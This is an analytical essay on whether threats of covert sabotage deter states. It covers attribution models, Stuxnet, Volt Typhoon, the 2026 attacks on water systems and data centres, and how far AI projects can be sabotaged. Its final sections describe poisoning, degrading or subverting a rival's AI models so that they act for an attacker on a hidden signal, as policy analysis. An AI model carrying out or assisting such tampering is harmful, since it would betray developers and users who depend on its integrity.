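In the model of Baliga and colleagues, some improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence and others weaken it. Reducing false alarms always helps, and so does catching more attacks if the defender can also tell who carried them out. By contrast, Karl Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, calls the ability to attribute covert attacks "unequivocally desirable".

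Baliga and colleagues give an example with two attackers and a defender that retaliates only when it is at least three-quarters sure who attacked. At first the defender misses a third of all attacks. When it detects an attack by the first attacker, the evidence always points to that attacker. When it detects one by the second, the evidence points to the first attacker half the time and unmistakably to the second the other half. Under these conditions, the first attacker uses 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and the second uses half.

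Suppose the defender now improves its sensors and detects every attack by the first attacker, but the newly detected ones look like the second attacker's work. Evidence that used to prove the second attacker's guilt no longer does, so the defender stops acting on it. The second attacker then strikes at every opportunity. Since many of its attacks look like the first attacker's, the defender also loses confidence in evidence against the first attacker. Both now strike whenever they can and the defender never retaliates, which leaves it worse off than when it missed the ambiguous attacks.

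More certainty can also backfire when there is only one attacker. In another example, an alarm detects three-quarters of attacks but also rings a quarter of the time when there is no attack. The attacker strikes 25 per cent of the time. The defender then gains a way to prove guilt beyond doubt in a quarter of attacks. Some attacks that would have set off the ordinary alarm are now proven instead, so a larger share of the remaining alarms are false and the defender is less willing to act on them. The attacker can now strike 33 per cent of the time.

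These results assume that attackers know how well the defender can detect and identify them. An improvement they don't know about can only help the defender. Mueller is therefore right about a secret capability, and about one that reliably identifies the attacker, but "unequivocally" is too strong.

A defender can also deter more attacks by committing in advance to a retaliation policy. The best policy leaves some attacks unanswered. In one example from Baliga and colleagues, a defender that can't commit retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is middling or strong. The best commitment is to ignore middling evidence and retaliate three-quarters of the time when the evidence is strong. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always reduces attacks, but adding a milder one can increase them, because an unsure defender is tempted to use the mild weapon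 where it would otherwise have used the strong one. Covert sabotage could easily tempt a defender in this way when it is responding to covert sabotage.

### Claims of strength that nobody can check

In the model, attackers know how much retaliation would hurt, but real attackers often don't when the weapon is secret. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt add this uncertainty to a version with a single attacker in *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), later published as *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022). Their defender is either strong or weak, and can freely claim to be either. The attacker hears the claim and decides whether to strike. The defender then sees an imperfect sign of whether an attack took place and decides whether to retaliate.

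Complete honesty is impossible in this game because some defenders would gain by lying if the attacker believed every claim. Partial honesty is possible, with strong defenders always claiming to be strong and weak ones sometimes claiming it. This requires that the defender is fairly good at attribution, that strong defenders are not too common, and that a weak defender's retaliation is too mild to deter an attacker that expects retaliation whatever it does.

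A defender's claims about its own strength can reduce attacks, mainly when it admits weakness. After claiming strength, the defender retaliates whatever it observes, so the attacker gains no safety by holding back. After admitting weakness, the defender retaliates only if it sees evidence of an attack, so holding back makes retaliation less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers that meet the model's conditions, that the defender notices 90 per cent of attacks, has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, and is strong one time in five. With suitable costs and benefits, the attacker strikes 99 per cent of the time after a claim of strength and 22 per cent of the time after an admission of weakness. Overall it strikes 68 per cent of the time, whereas it could end up striking every time if it ignored what the defender said.

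A state that boasts deters very little if it will punish the innocent along with the guilty. Welburn and colleagues also find cases in which the defender gains by encouraging attacks, because more attacks mean fewer mistaken reprisals and the defender may be able to draw them when it is strong. They suggest asking whether deterrence should be the goal. It probably still should be for a state worried about its power grid, where one successful attack could be disastrous.

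### Sabotage that passes for incompetence

A saboteur may prefer that the victim never suspects an attack. Vićić and colleagues use the term "clandestine distortion" for a hidden attack that makes a state underestimate its own chance of success. Their main example is Stuxnet, because the Americans and Israelis behind it wanted the Iranians to blame their own engineers. They also say that Soviet saboteurs damaged bridges and other infrastructure in peacetime in ways that looked accidental.

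Hidden sabotage can lower a government's estimate of its project's chance of success. This works together with open pressure, such as sanctions, that the government can escape by giving up the project. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme would be worth 100 if it succeeded and that continuing it means 40 in losses from sanctions. A government that sees a 0.6 chance of success expects to gain 60, which is more than it would lose, so it continues. If unexplained failures lower its estimate to 0.3, the expected gain falls to 30 and it should stop. Sabotage can therefore contribute to coercion even if the victim doesn't know that anyone has attacked it.

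Sabotage loses its effect as the target learns to expect it. A government that suspects sabotage will stop treating every failure as a sign of its own incompetence, and may return its estimated chance of success to 0.5. Vićić and colleagues find that, in the extreme case, sabotage brings the saboteur no benefit, yet the saboteur has to continue. If the sabotage stopped, the target would see better results while still allowing for sabotage, and would become more confident than ever.

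Clandestine distortion is flawed as a deterrent because it sends no warning. It can slow a programme, and may even persuade a government to abandon one, but the government gives up because it thinks the programme will fail, and learns nothing about what a rival will do if it tries again. To warn a rival, a state has to make it believe that sabotage is possible, but distortion works only if the rival does not suspect sabotage.

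### Silence and credit

A coercer normally wants the target to know who did the damage. Martin Libicki, cited by Blagden, reasons that the target must link the damage to the coercer if it is to change its behaviour as the coercer wants. Yet governments tend neither to confirm nor to deny covert operations. Admitting one would put the victim under public pressure to retaliate, whereas deniability lets both sides keep the conflict limited. Admission may also help investigators work out how the saboteur got in.

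A government can't hide its role in an attack by denying only the operations it did not carry out. If it truthfully denied nine attacks and said nothing about the tenth, everyone would take its silence as a confession. It therefore has to respond to all ten in the same way, so the victim of the tenth learns nothing from its response. States that did nothing can't clear themselves by denying involvement either, since a guilty state could make the same denial.

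The saboteur could tell the victim privately that it carried out the attack. The message has to contain something only the saboteur would know, because false claims of credit are easy to make. After hackers broke into the Democratic National Committee's servers in 2016, someone calling himself Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a Romanian who had done it alone. American authorities later concluded that Russian intelligence officers had invented him as cover. A saboteur that proves its claim by describing how it got access also helps the victim make repairs, so the cyber commitment problem arises after the attack as well as before it.

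### Punishing an interest instead of a culprit

Blagden argues that a victim can sometimes retaliate without identifying the attacker. An attacker that uses sabotage for coercion wants its victim to change its behaviour, and the change it wants reveals something it values. The victim can threaten that interest even if several states share it. In Blagden's example, Russia knows that a NATO member attacked it but not which one. Russia could still harm an interest that all the members share, which would hurt the attacker along with the rest. He acknowledges that such retaliation may hurt innocent states and civilians, provoke a political backlash and make escalation harder to control.

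A threat to punish a group collectively deters each member less when the other members are likely to attack anyway. Suppose the victim detects every attack and always responds by damaging an interest the group shares. If there is a 0.1 chance that some other member attacks, a state that attacks raises its chance of punishment from 0.1 to 1. If the chance is 0.6, attacking raises it only from 0.6 to 1, and a state that holds back will usually be punished for what its partners do. Collective punishment might lead partners to restrain one another, but they would first have to find out which of them was responsible.

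The argument also depends on the victim being able to infer from the attack what the attacker wants. Sabotage of an AI project may reveal only that somebody wants the project slowed, as every competitor does. To threaten all of them at once, the victim would need to find an interest that they share and that it can damage without unacceptable losses of its own. Blagden's method looks more useful in a territorial dispute, where few states have a stake and the demand is clear.

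### Does a threat to disable an AI project need attribution?

Mueller considers how a state that leads the race to advanced AI could deter rivals from attacking its projects. He notes that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, but a rival that expects its sabotage to stay hidden may be very difficult to deter with threats of retaliation. He adds that attacks subtle enough to hide may do less damage. Blagden observes that as attacks become more severe, fewer states can carry them out and the victim is more determined to respond. Anonymity is therefore likely to protect repeated minor interference better than one crippling attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists clear attribution among the conditions that make nuclear deterrence stable, because a country under nuclear attack knows whom to retaliate against.

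These objections apply to threats of punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja defend a threat to disable a dangerous project before it succeeds, and attribution matters much less for that. Sabotage can ruin a training run whether or not the developer learns who did it. Anonymity even strengthens the threat by making reprisals less likely.

A developer deciding whether to start a project also needs to know only how likely somebody is to stop it. If four rivals each have an independent 0.3 chance of stopping it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 0.76. That is above the two-thirds needed in the earlier example of denial, so the four together could deter the project, although none could alone.

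Attribution matters again once the developer wants to comply. One rival may object only to fully autonomous AI research, another to any model above a certain size, and a third to the developer having any lead at all. After an anonymous attack, the developer doesn't know whose demand it failed to meet or who to negotiate with. If it satisfies one of the four rivals completely, the chance of sabotage falls only from 0.76 to 0.66, so it gains little by giving up part of its programme.

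The four could reduce this difficulty by agreeing on and announcing a single demand. The developer would then know what to do without knowing which of them was ready to sabotage it. But if sabotage continued after the developer complied, it could not tell which of the four had broken the bargain. Each of them could go on slowing a competitor while suspicion fell on the most aggressive of the others.

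## Have threats of cyber sabotage changed what states do?

A threat deters a state only if that state was inclined to act, understood the threat and held back because of it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a state was inclined to act or why it held back. Booth and Reddie point out that when one country threatens another and no attack follows, the threat may have worked or the other country may never have planned to attack. There is therefore much better evidence that sabotage has happened than that threats of it have restrained states, and the four most relevant cases are all open to dispute.

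### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It took over the Siemens controllers that ran the centrifuges and varied the rotor speeds until machines broke, while the control room saw normal readings. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and they considered the worm a plausible cause.

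The worm also spread far beyond Natanz. By September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, about 60 per cent of them in Iran, according to *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec. Its destructive part ran only where it found the specific equipment used at Natanz, so nearly all the other machines were not physically damaged. But the spread helped outsiders discover the worm.

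Estimates of how long the attacks delayed Iran's enrichment programme differ widely. Sanger (2012) reported in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that other experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the attacks, and that Iran may even have benefited by learning where it was vulnerable. The delay is hard to estimate partly because Iran's centrifuges often broke without sabotage. Kim Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014) gives a normal replacement rate of up to a tenth a year, or 870 of roughly 8,700 machines. Losing 1,000 in a few months is clearly abnormal, but some of those would have failed anyway, and nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded without the worm.

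The attackers sent no warning because they wanted Iran to blame its own engineers. According to Defense One's *Why US Officials Are Revealing More about Cyber Ops*, American officials denied involvement even after the discovery, gave no authorised comments, and spoke to selected reporters only once the press was already discussing the operation.

Iran repaired the damage and continued its nuclear program. It had about 19,000 centrifuges installed by the time it accepted limits on the program in 2015, after years of sanctions and negotiation. It also built up its own cyber forces. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over attacks on dozens of US financial companies between 2011 and 2013.

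Stuxnet is very good evidence that a state can secretly break some of a rival's best-guarded equipment. We can learn almost nothing about deterrence from it, because nobody told Iran which conduct would trigger the damage or which would end it. Fear of more sabotage might have kept Iran from expanding its nuclear program even faster, but the public record contains no sign of that.

### Reported American access to Russia's power grid

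Sanger and Perlroth's *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia's Power Grid* (*New York Times*, June 2019) reported, citing current and former officials, that the United States had stepped up its placement of malicious code inside the Russian grid. Nobody suggested that the code had cut off any power.

Any threat came from the disclosure itself. National Security Council officials told the newspaper that they had no security concerns about the details, which the reporters took as a possible hint that Washington wanted Russia to notice. A few days earlier John Bolton, the national security adviser, had said publicly that states running cyber operations against the United States would face consequences. President Trump, who would have to order the weapon's use, then called the report untrue and accused the newspaper of treason, so Russia received conflicting signals within about a week.

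Defense One describes other disclosures by the Trump administration as costly signals, and distinguishes two kinds. A sunk-cost signal uses up something valuable, such as a cyber tool that will be harder to use a second time. A hand-tying signal is a public commitment that a government can't drop without losing credibility. By these standards, the grid report was a weak signal. It didn't tell Russia enough to find the code, so Washington gave up little, and the president's denial left him free not to act.

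Russian operations against the United States continued. Kravetz recounts how Russia's foreign intelligence service got into American government agencies and companies through software from the firm SolarWinds, a breach discovered in December 2020. American intelligence agencies also concluded that Russia had tried to influence that year's presidential election. Russia had not blacked out an American city before the report, and it did not do so afterward.

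Whether the threat failed depends on what it was meant to prevent. If Washington wanted to stop espionage or election interference, the threat failed. If it wanted only to prevent an attack on the American grid, the outcome is consistent with success, but equally consistent with Russia having had no plan for such an attack in 2019. No official said publicly which actions the threat was meant to deter, so outsiders can't tell which reading is right, and Russian officials may not have known which actions it covered either.

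### Chinese footholds in American infrastructure

Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that Microsoft named in 2023, is the clearest public case of prepositioned access. In February 2024 CISA, the US agency that helps to protect infrastructure, reported in a joint advisory with the FBI, the National Security Agency and allied governments that the group had compromised American communications, energy, transport and water systems, in some cases for at least five years. The group's targets and behaviour did not look like ordinary espionage, and the agencies judged with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis or war.

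China normally denies any part in the Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure. American officials were used to hearing their Chinese counterparts blame a criminal outfit, according to Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. But at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, the Chinese delegation linked years of intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan, according to the *Journal*'s account, quoted in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025). The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* adds that American officials concluded that China wanted to scare the United States away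 from a conflict over Taiwan.

The evidence for this signal is thin because it consists of unnamed people's recollections of ambiguous remarks. Still, the signal is closer to a deterrent threat than anything in the Stuxnet case, because it connected a hidden weapon with a subject on which China wanted restraint. It also avoided part of the cyber commitment problem. American investigators had already found and published much of the access, so the Chinese side could refer to it without revealing anything new. The audience was odd, though, because the American delegation represented an administration with about a month left in office.

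The United States responded by trying to remove the intruders. The FBI had already obtained a court order to clear malware from hundreds of hijacked routers, and federal authorities moved against another China-backed operation in 2026, as Jones reported. The United States also continued to support Taiwan, announcing arms sales worth about $11 billion in December 2025.

If the threat aimed to reduce that support, it had no visible effect. If it aimed to keep American forces out of a war, its effect is unknown because no such war has happened. A president deciding whether to defend Taiwan might well consider the risk of blackouts at home, but he would also consider Chinese missiles, the economy and nuclear escalation. It would be hard to work out afterwards how much the footholds had influenced his decision.

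### The attacks on American water systems in 2026

The most recent case took place during the war with Iran. American and Israeli strikes began at the end of February 2026. In April the FBI and CISA warned in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) about attacks on the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. CISA (2026) announced an update with newly observed targets on 22 July, and water systems began to fail four days later.

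In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped, and workers took a couple of hours to restore the flow by hand. Clayton County, Georgia, briefly told residents to boil their water. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports both incidents and adds that the FBI confirmed attacks in at least seven states. Unnamed sources in CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026) gave a higher count. CISA said hackers had targeted more than 100 exposed water systems in July, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026). In some cases they changed passwords to lock operators out.

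The US government has not officially named a culprit for the attacks on US water systems. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, calls them Iranian and "months in the making", and an unnamed expert told NPR that intelligence pointed to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. But DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, reported that a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran without directly presenting evidence against it. According to Reuters' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*, federal officials still had not formally linked Iran to the attacks by 19 August, and Trump had said on 31 July that he did not believe Iran was involved, blaming Minnesota instead.

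If Iran was responsible, it sent no clear message at the time. Neither the government nor the best-known Iranian hacking groups claimed the attacks. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told NPR that Iran was showing it could cut off water to military sites and data centres, but this was his interpretation. About a month later, a group called APT Iran made an explicit threat on Telegram, writing that critical events would soon hit American energy, water and telecommunications. MundoNow's *Iran Cyberattack Attempts Target U.S. Energy and Telecom Systems* (2026) reports that the group said Washington had ignored earlier warnings to stop attacking Iran. The Greek news site Newsbomb notes that the channel offered no proof that it had breached any systems.

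Iranian threats of this kind are sometimes followed by attacks. In March, the Iran-linked group Handala threatened the FBI and then broke into its director's personal email (Combs, 2026, *Iran's cyber attack strategy is 'perfect weapon' against US*). But breaking into a personal email account is much easier than shutting down a power grid.

The water attacks did not stop the United States from striking Iran. At the start of September it struck Iranian targets twice in 48 hours, and Iran attacked American bases in four countries. Before that, there had been about a month without fighting on that scale, starting at roughly the time the pumps failed. The only evidence that the water attacks caused the lull is the timing, and the president had publicly denied that Iran was behind them. Unless that denial was for show, the attacks could hardly have persuaded him to hold back, because he blamed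 the incompetence of US state officials.

A threat meant to make the United States end its strikes probably did not work. That would be a failure of compellence by a fairly weak state using crude methods against poorly protected plants, so it doesn't tell us much about what a stronger state could achieve with a better weapon.

The Iranian case also shows that a quiet period can look like successful deterrence and still be short. After American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, CISA saw no coordinated campaign in the United States that it could attribute to Iran, according to Computer Weekly's *US CISA agency extends Iran cyber alert, warns of CNI threat*. Lyngaas (2025), in *Iranian hackers could target American defense companies working in Israel*, also found no reports of high-impact Iranian hacks. About nine months later, in March 2026, hackers with ties to Iran broke into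 the American medical technology company Stryker and destroyed data, according to NPR. Iran may really have been holding back in 2025, when it could still hope that restraint would keep it out of a longer war. By March 2026 American and Israeli strikes had begun again, so holding back offered little safety.

### What the datasets count

Four cases are too few to give a success rate. The best-known attempt to find one is *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness. They collected 192 publicly known cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014. For each one, they recorded the attacker, the target, the type of operation, the severity of its effects and whether the target made an observable concession. The types were espionage; disruption, which is low-effort harassment such as knocking a website offline; and degradation,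 which damages the target's systems or capabilities, as Stuxnet did.

Cyber operations changed the target state's behaviour in 11 of the 192 cases, or just under 6 per cent. Operations that degraded the target's systems succeeded more often than milder ones. The attacker had usually applied other pressure as well, such as sanctions or military threats, so not all 11 changes can be attributed to the cyber operation alone.

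Later versions of the dataset cover 272 operations up to 2016 and 429 up to 2020. *Expanding the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset* (Maness et al., 2023) describes the larger version, which ends before the discovery of Volt Typhoon and the water attacks. The dataset can include only operations that somebody discovered, publicly reported and traced to a state.

The 6 per cent figure is easy to misuse because it counts all 192 operations, many of which were espionage and didn't seek a concession. The success rate for attempts at coercion alone could be much higher. To take an invented number, if only 60 of the operations had been attempts at coercion, and all 11 concessions came from those, the rate would be 18 per cent. That is about the same as the lower of the success rates that Pauly cites for American threats in general.

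A more basic limit is that a list of incidents leaves out the attacks that threats prevented. If rivals planned 100 attacks and threats prevented 90 of them, the dataset would contain ten attacks. It would also contain ten if rivals planned only ten and threats prevented none, so a researcher could not tell from the list which had happened.

For the same reason, a successful act of sabotage doesn't show that threats of sabotage deter. Sabotage can weaken a rival by breaking its machines, whatever the rival thinks about the future. It can also compel a rival to change its behaviour, but that rival has just suffered the damage and knows the weapon exists, while a state facing only a threat has to believe in a weapon it hasn't seen. This biases the record of compellence towards overstating how well threats deter. But Schelling thought it easier to keep a rival from starting something than to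 make it stop or undo what it has done, which would bias the record the other way, so threats might deter better than 6 per cent suggests. We can't tell from the data which bias is larger.

### What the undamaged American grid can prove

People who think cyber deterrence works often argue that something must be holding Russia and China back. Both countries have capable hackers, and the American grid has many weaknesses, yet no rival is publicly known to have caused a major blackout in the United States.

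Something has probably kept other states from attacking the American power grid, but the argument that this shows deterrence requires that something to be a threat. Booth and Reddie separate two meanings of "cyber deterrence" that this argument tends to confuse: deterring a cyberattack by any means, including bombs and sanctions, and deterring any sort of act by threatening a cyberattack. The absence of attacks on the grid could at best support the first. Even the US Defense Department seems doubtful about the second. Its 2023 cyber strategy stated that cyber capabilities held in reserve or used in isolation "render little deterrent effect on their own".

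A decade without a major attack on the grid is weak evidence that threats of cyber retaliation in particular are essential to keeping it safe. Suppose an analyst starts with a probability of 0.5 that they are essential. If they are essential and working, the analyst expects a decade without a major attack with probability 0.9. If they are not essential, other causes still make such a decade fairly likely, say 0.8. After a decade without a major attack, the probability that the threats are essential rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. These numbers are illustrative, but the result will be similar whenever the other causes are strong enough to prevent a major attack by themselves.

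There are at least four such causes. One is that a rival may have no reason to black out American cities outside a war. Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid, which began in 2015, fit this explanation because Russia was already fighting Ukraine. But fear of retaliation could also explain why Russia attacked Ukraine's grid and not the American one, since Ukraine could do much less to Russia in return. The comparison therefore can't show which explanation is right.

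Technical difficulty is another possible explanation for why critical systems have kept running. The events of 2026 suggest that stopping a power plant is much easier than stopping a grid. Hackers reportedly shut down a small British power plant for four days, but nobody lost power, according to *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026). Iran was again the suspect, according to *Iran-linked hackers blamed for taking down U.K. power plant for first time* (CBS News, 2026). Attempts on American energy and telecommunications systems that summer apparently achieved nothing, according to MundoNow. Iran had a motive by then and was already under attack, so lack of ability explains better than fear why those systems kept running. That explanation doesn't fit Russia, which has shown in Ukraine that it can cut off power.

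A rival may also be deterred by the threat of retaliation outside cyberspace, such as air strikes or sanctions, rather than by hidden code. Since 2022 Russia has had a strong motive to hurt the United States, which armed Ukraine, and it has experience attacking power grids, yet it is not known to have blacked out an American city. Fear of war with NATO is probably the best explanation, though Moscow may also have doubted that a blackout would reduce American aid.

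Finally, an attack would use up the access it depends on, so an intruder may prefer to keep a foothold for spying or for a more important day. This can't be the whole explanation in China's case. When American agencies exposed Volt Typhoon and began to remove it, the hackers were going to lose many of their footholds anyway. If they had held back only to keep their access, they should have used those footholds before losing them, but they didn't.

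The explanations predict different behaviour, so better evidence could help to choose between them.

| Why a capable rival leaves the grid alone | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It fears cyber retaliation | It holds back more after it learns of a new American cyber capability, and less after it improves its own defences |
| It fears military or economic retaliation | It attacks similar grids in countries that cannot strike back, even when its quarrel with them is no worse |
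| It has no motive outside war | Its internal papers contain no proposal for a peacetime attack, and attacks begin soon after fighting does |
| It lacks the ability | Investigators find failed attempts, or malware that would not have worked |
| It wants to keep its access | It attacks when it is about to lose a foothold, or when it has plenty to spare |

The top row matters most for threats of covert sabotage, but it has the weakest public evidence. A *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval reposted in Russian argues that China's centralised infrastructure and state-controlled networks let it attack with more confidence that it could withstand a cyber response. If fear of cyber retaliation were the main restraint, China should then be bolder than rivals with weaker defences. China has been bold in gaining access, but it hasn't used that access to cause a blackout. Either the essay overrates China's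 defences or something other than fear of American cyber retaliation is restraining China.

Records of actual decisions, such as the minutes of a meeting where a leader rejected a planned attack and gave the reason, would be better and more direct evidence than any of these comparisons. Such records usually stay secret for decades, so researchers have turned to wargames.

### Constant contest instead of threats

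In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that looking for deterrence in this record is mostly a mistake. In their view, states in cyberspace seldom threaten and wait, because they gain more by acting all the time. Networks connect every rival to every other, software changes daily, and each change opens some weaknesses and closes others. A state that holds back while its rivals keep probing will therefore fall behind. In most operations, the intruder takes an advantage without trying to persuade anyone, for example by stealing designs or gaining a foothold in a network, and leaves the victim to deal with it.

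In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted "persistent engagement", an approach based on the view that security comes from finding weaknesses before a rival does and disrupting the rival's operations as they develop. Its teams have since searched for hostile tools inside allied countries' networks, and have sometimes published what they found so that companies could defend against it.

The theory fits much of the record. China planted footholds and the United States removed them. American operators reportedly entered Russia's grid while Russian spies were entering American agencies. In neither case does a rival seem to have weighed a threat and backed down. The pattern may be older than computers. Kravetz finds that Cold War espionage, sabotage and subversion rarely produced lasting changes in a rival's policy, and that exposure rarely ended them. The United States convicted the Soviet spy Rudolf Abel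 in 1957, and the Soviet Union shot down the American pilot Francis Gary Powers in 1960 and tried him. The two countries later exchanged the prisoners and continued spying on each other.

The theory's supporters accept that threats of military retaliation may prevent cyberattacks as destructive as an armed attack. They claim only that threats do little about the constant activity below that level. Their position is consistent with a lack of severe attacks on power grids, but it is hard to refute, because supporters can credit deterrence when no severe attack comes and still say the theory predicted the minor ones. The effect of persistent engagement is also hard to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that its disruptions prevented.

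Constant operations inside a rival's networks also make it harder for a state to use threats, because the rival has reason to expect more intrusion even if it complies. The rival might still distinguish routine spying from damage, and after years of practice each side may have a fair idea of what the other will tolerate. But a foothold in the power grid could be meant for spying or for sabotage.

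## How far can a rival's AI development be sabotaged?

States have secretly broken centrifuges and entered power grids, but there is no well-documented public case of a state secretly ruining a rival's AI model. Dave Banerjee of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out, however, that the most successful sabotage is the kind nobody hears about. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, states can be expected to hold one another back through threats of sabotage only if AI development is easy enough to sabotage. The public evidence on how easy it is comes mainly from experiments on fairly small models and open attacks on data centres in 2026.

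### What an AI project depends on

Developers train a model by running a huge amount of data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The project depends on the data, code and weights, tens of thousands of chips with power and cooling, and the people who run it all. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe weaknesses at every technical level, from the chips to the ready-made models that developers download. In early 2024, for example, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

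A developer can keep copies of its data, code and weights in several places at little cost compared with making them again, but it can't copy chips, power lines or buildings. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of national competition by researchers from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, compares large data centres with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. It estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's site in Indiana draws about 751 megawatts and has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. The most densely packed chips need liquid cooling, which older data centres can't provide without rebuilding, so a developer that loses such a site can't simply rent ordinary server space.

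A saboteur may want to slow a rival's AI project, make its models worse ("model sabotage"), or make them serve the saboteur ("model subversion"). Both terms come from *AI Integrity*, a report for IAPS by Banerjee and Aarne (2026).

| Aim | How visible it is | How long the damage lasts | How the victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the project | The delay is obvious, but its cause may not be | Days for a crashed training run, months or more for lost chips and buildings | Restarts from a saved copy, moves the work elsewhere, replaces equipment |
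| Make its models worse | Tests reveal a large loss of ability, but a small one can pass for poor engineering | Until engineers find the cause | Goes back to a copy from before the damage and retrains |
| Make its models serve the attacker | Hidden until the right signal or occasion | Possibly as long as the model is in use | Searches the training data, retrains, and restricts what the model may do |

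### Slowing a project

During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. If they save one every day, an attack that crashes the run sets training back by at most a day plus the time for repairs.

A fault can do much more damage if nobody notices it at first. Suppose a saboteur starts corrupting a training run on day 40, and engineers notice on day 70 and need ten days to find the cause. They have to go back to the last sound checkpoint, so they lose 30 days of training and 10 days of searching. If they kept only the past week's checkpoints, they have to start again and lose all 80 days. A saboteur might therefore prefer a subtle fault to an obvious crash, and a developer has reason to keep old checkpoints even when a run seems healthy. Banerjee and Aarne do not cover attacks on training software in their report, but they call them "quite plausible",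 especially in an intense race between the United States and China.

A delay of this size may not deter anybody. In the earlier example of denial, a project cost 5 and success was worth 15, for a net gain of 10. Suppose sabotage only delays the project and the late result is still worth 9. The developer then comes out 4 ahead even if sabotage is certain, so it has no reason to give up. Delay would deter only if a late result were almost worthless, which is conceivable when a competitor is close behind.

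### The data-centre strikes of 2026

Destroying equipment causes longer delays, as two wars have now shown. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and fire suppression caused water damage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that most customers were able to resume their operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. But in September, six months after the strikes, Amazon concluded that it could not restore the data and resources held only at two of the sites.

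In October 2026 Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, sometimes called Russia's Google, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centres. People across Russia had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around. A few days later Ukraine hit a data centre that the bank Sberbank was still building. Yandex can probably restore email long before it can replace any lost AI hardware. Its three supercomputers were in the data centres that Ukraine struck, and they run on American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia would struggle to buy again. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set back Russian AI work but have minimal effect on the global race, since Russia was already years behind.

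The Gulf case suggests that a project which keeps copies of its weights and data in several places will not lose them to a strike. Its computing power is harder to protect, though spreading it out helps. Suppose a developer divides a training run equally among five sites and loses one with 100 days of work remaining. The rest of the run proceeds at 80 per cent of the original speed and takes 125 days instead of 100. If all the chips had been at the lost site, work would have stopped until the developer found or built another. This example assumes that the sites can share one training run efficiently, which takes very good connections between them. It also assumes that the attacker can reach only one site, whereas Ukraine struck three of Yandex's.

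Open attacks may also affect where companies build. Iran has threatened the Stargate campus in the Emirates, originally planned to cover ten square miles, and the project is reportedly under review. This is some evidence that strikes and threats can make companies move an AI project, but not that they can stop one. Iran and Ukraine were both at war and made little effort to hide their attacks, so their success with drones isn't evidence of what covert sabotage could achieve. A hacker who interfered with a site's cooling or power controls would leave less evidence of who was responsible, but the operators would notice the problem at once.

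### Making the models worse

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a quieter method, in which hackers degrade the training process so that the finished model is mediocre. They compare this with Stuxnet. The comparison fits in one respect, because a developer attempting something new doesn't know exactly how good its model should be, just as Iran didn't know how many centrifuge failures to expect.

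AI developers constantly test their models during training and compare the results with those of earlier models. If scores normally vary by two points between similar runs, a saboteur could lower scores by one point without attracting attention, but that would be unlikely to keep a rival from building superintelligence. A loss of 20 points might, but it would also prompt an investigation. Banerjee and Aarne therefore consider a general loss of ability relatively easy to detect.

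They say the same of direct tampering with the weights. Random changes to the weights make a model abruptly worse at predicting its data, which a developer can see by comparing it with the record from earlier checkpoints. An attacker could also replace the whole model with a poisoned one. A developer can catch this with a checksum, a short code computed from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file.

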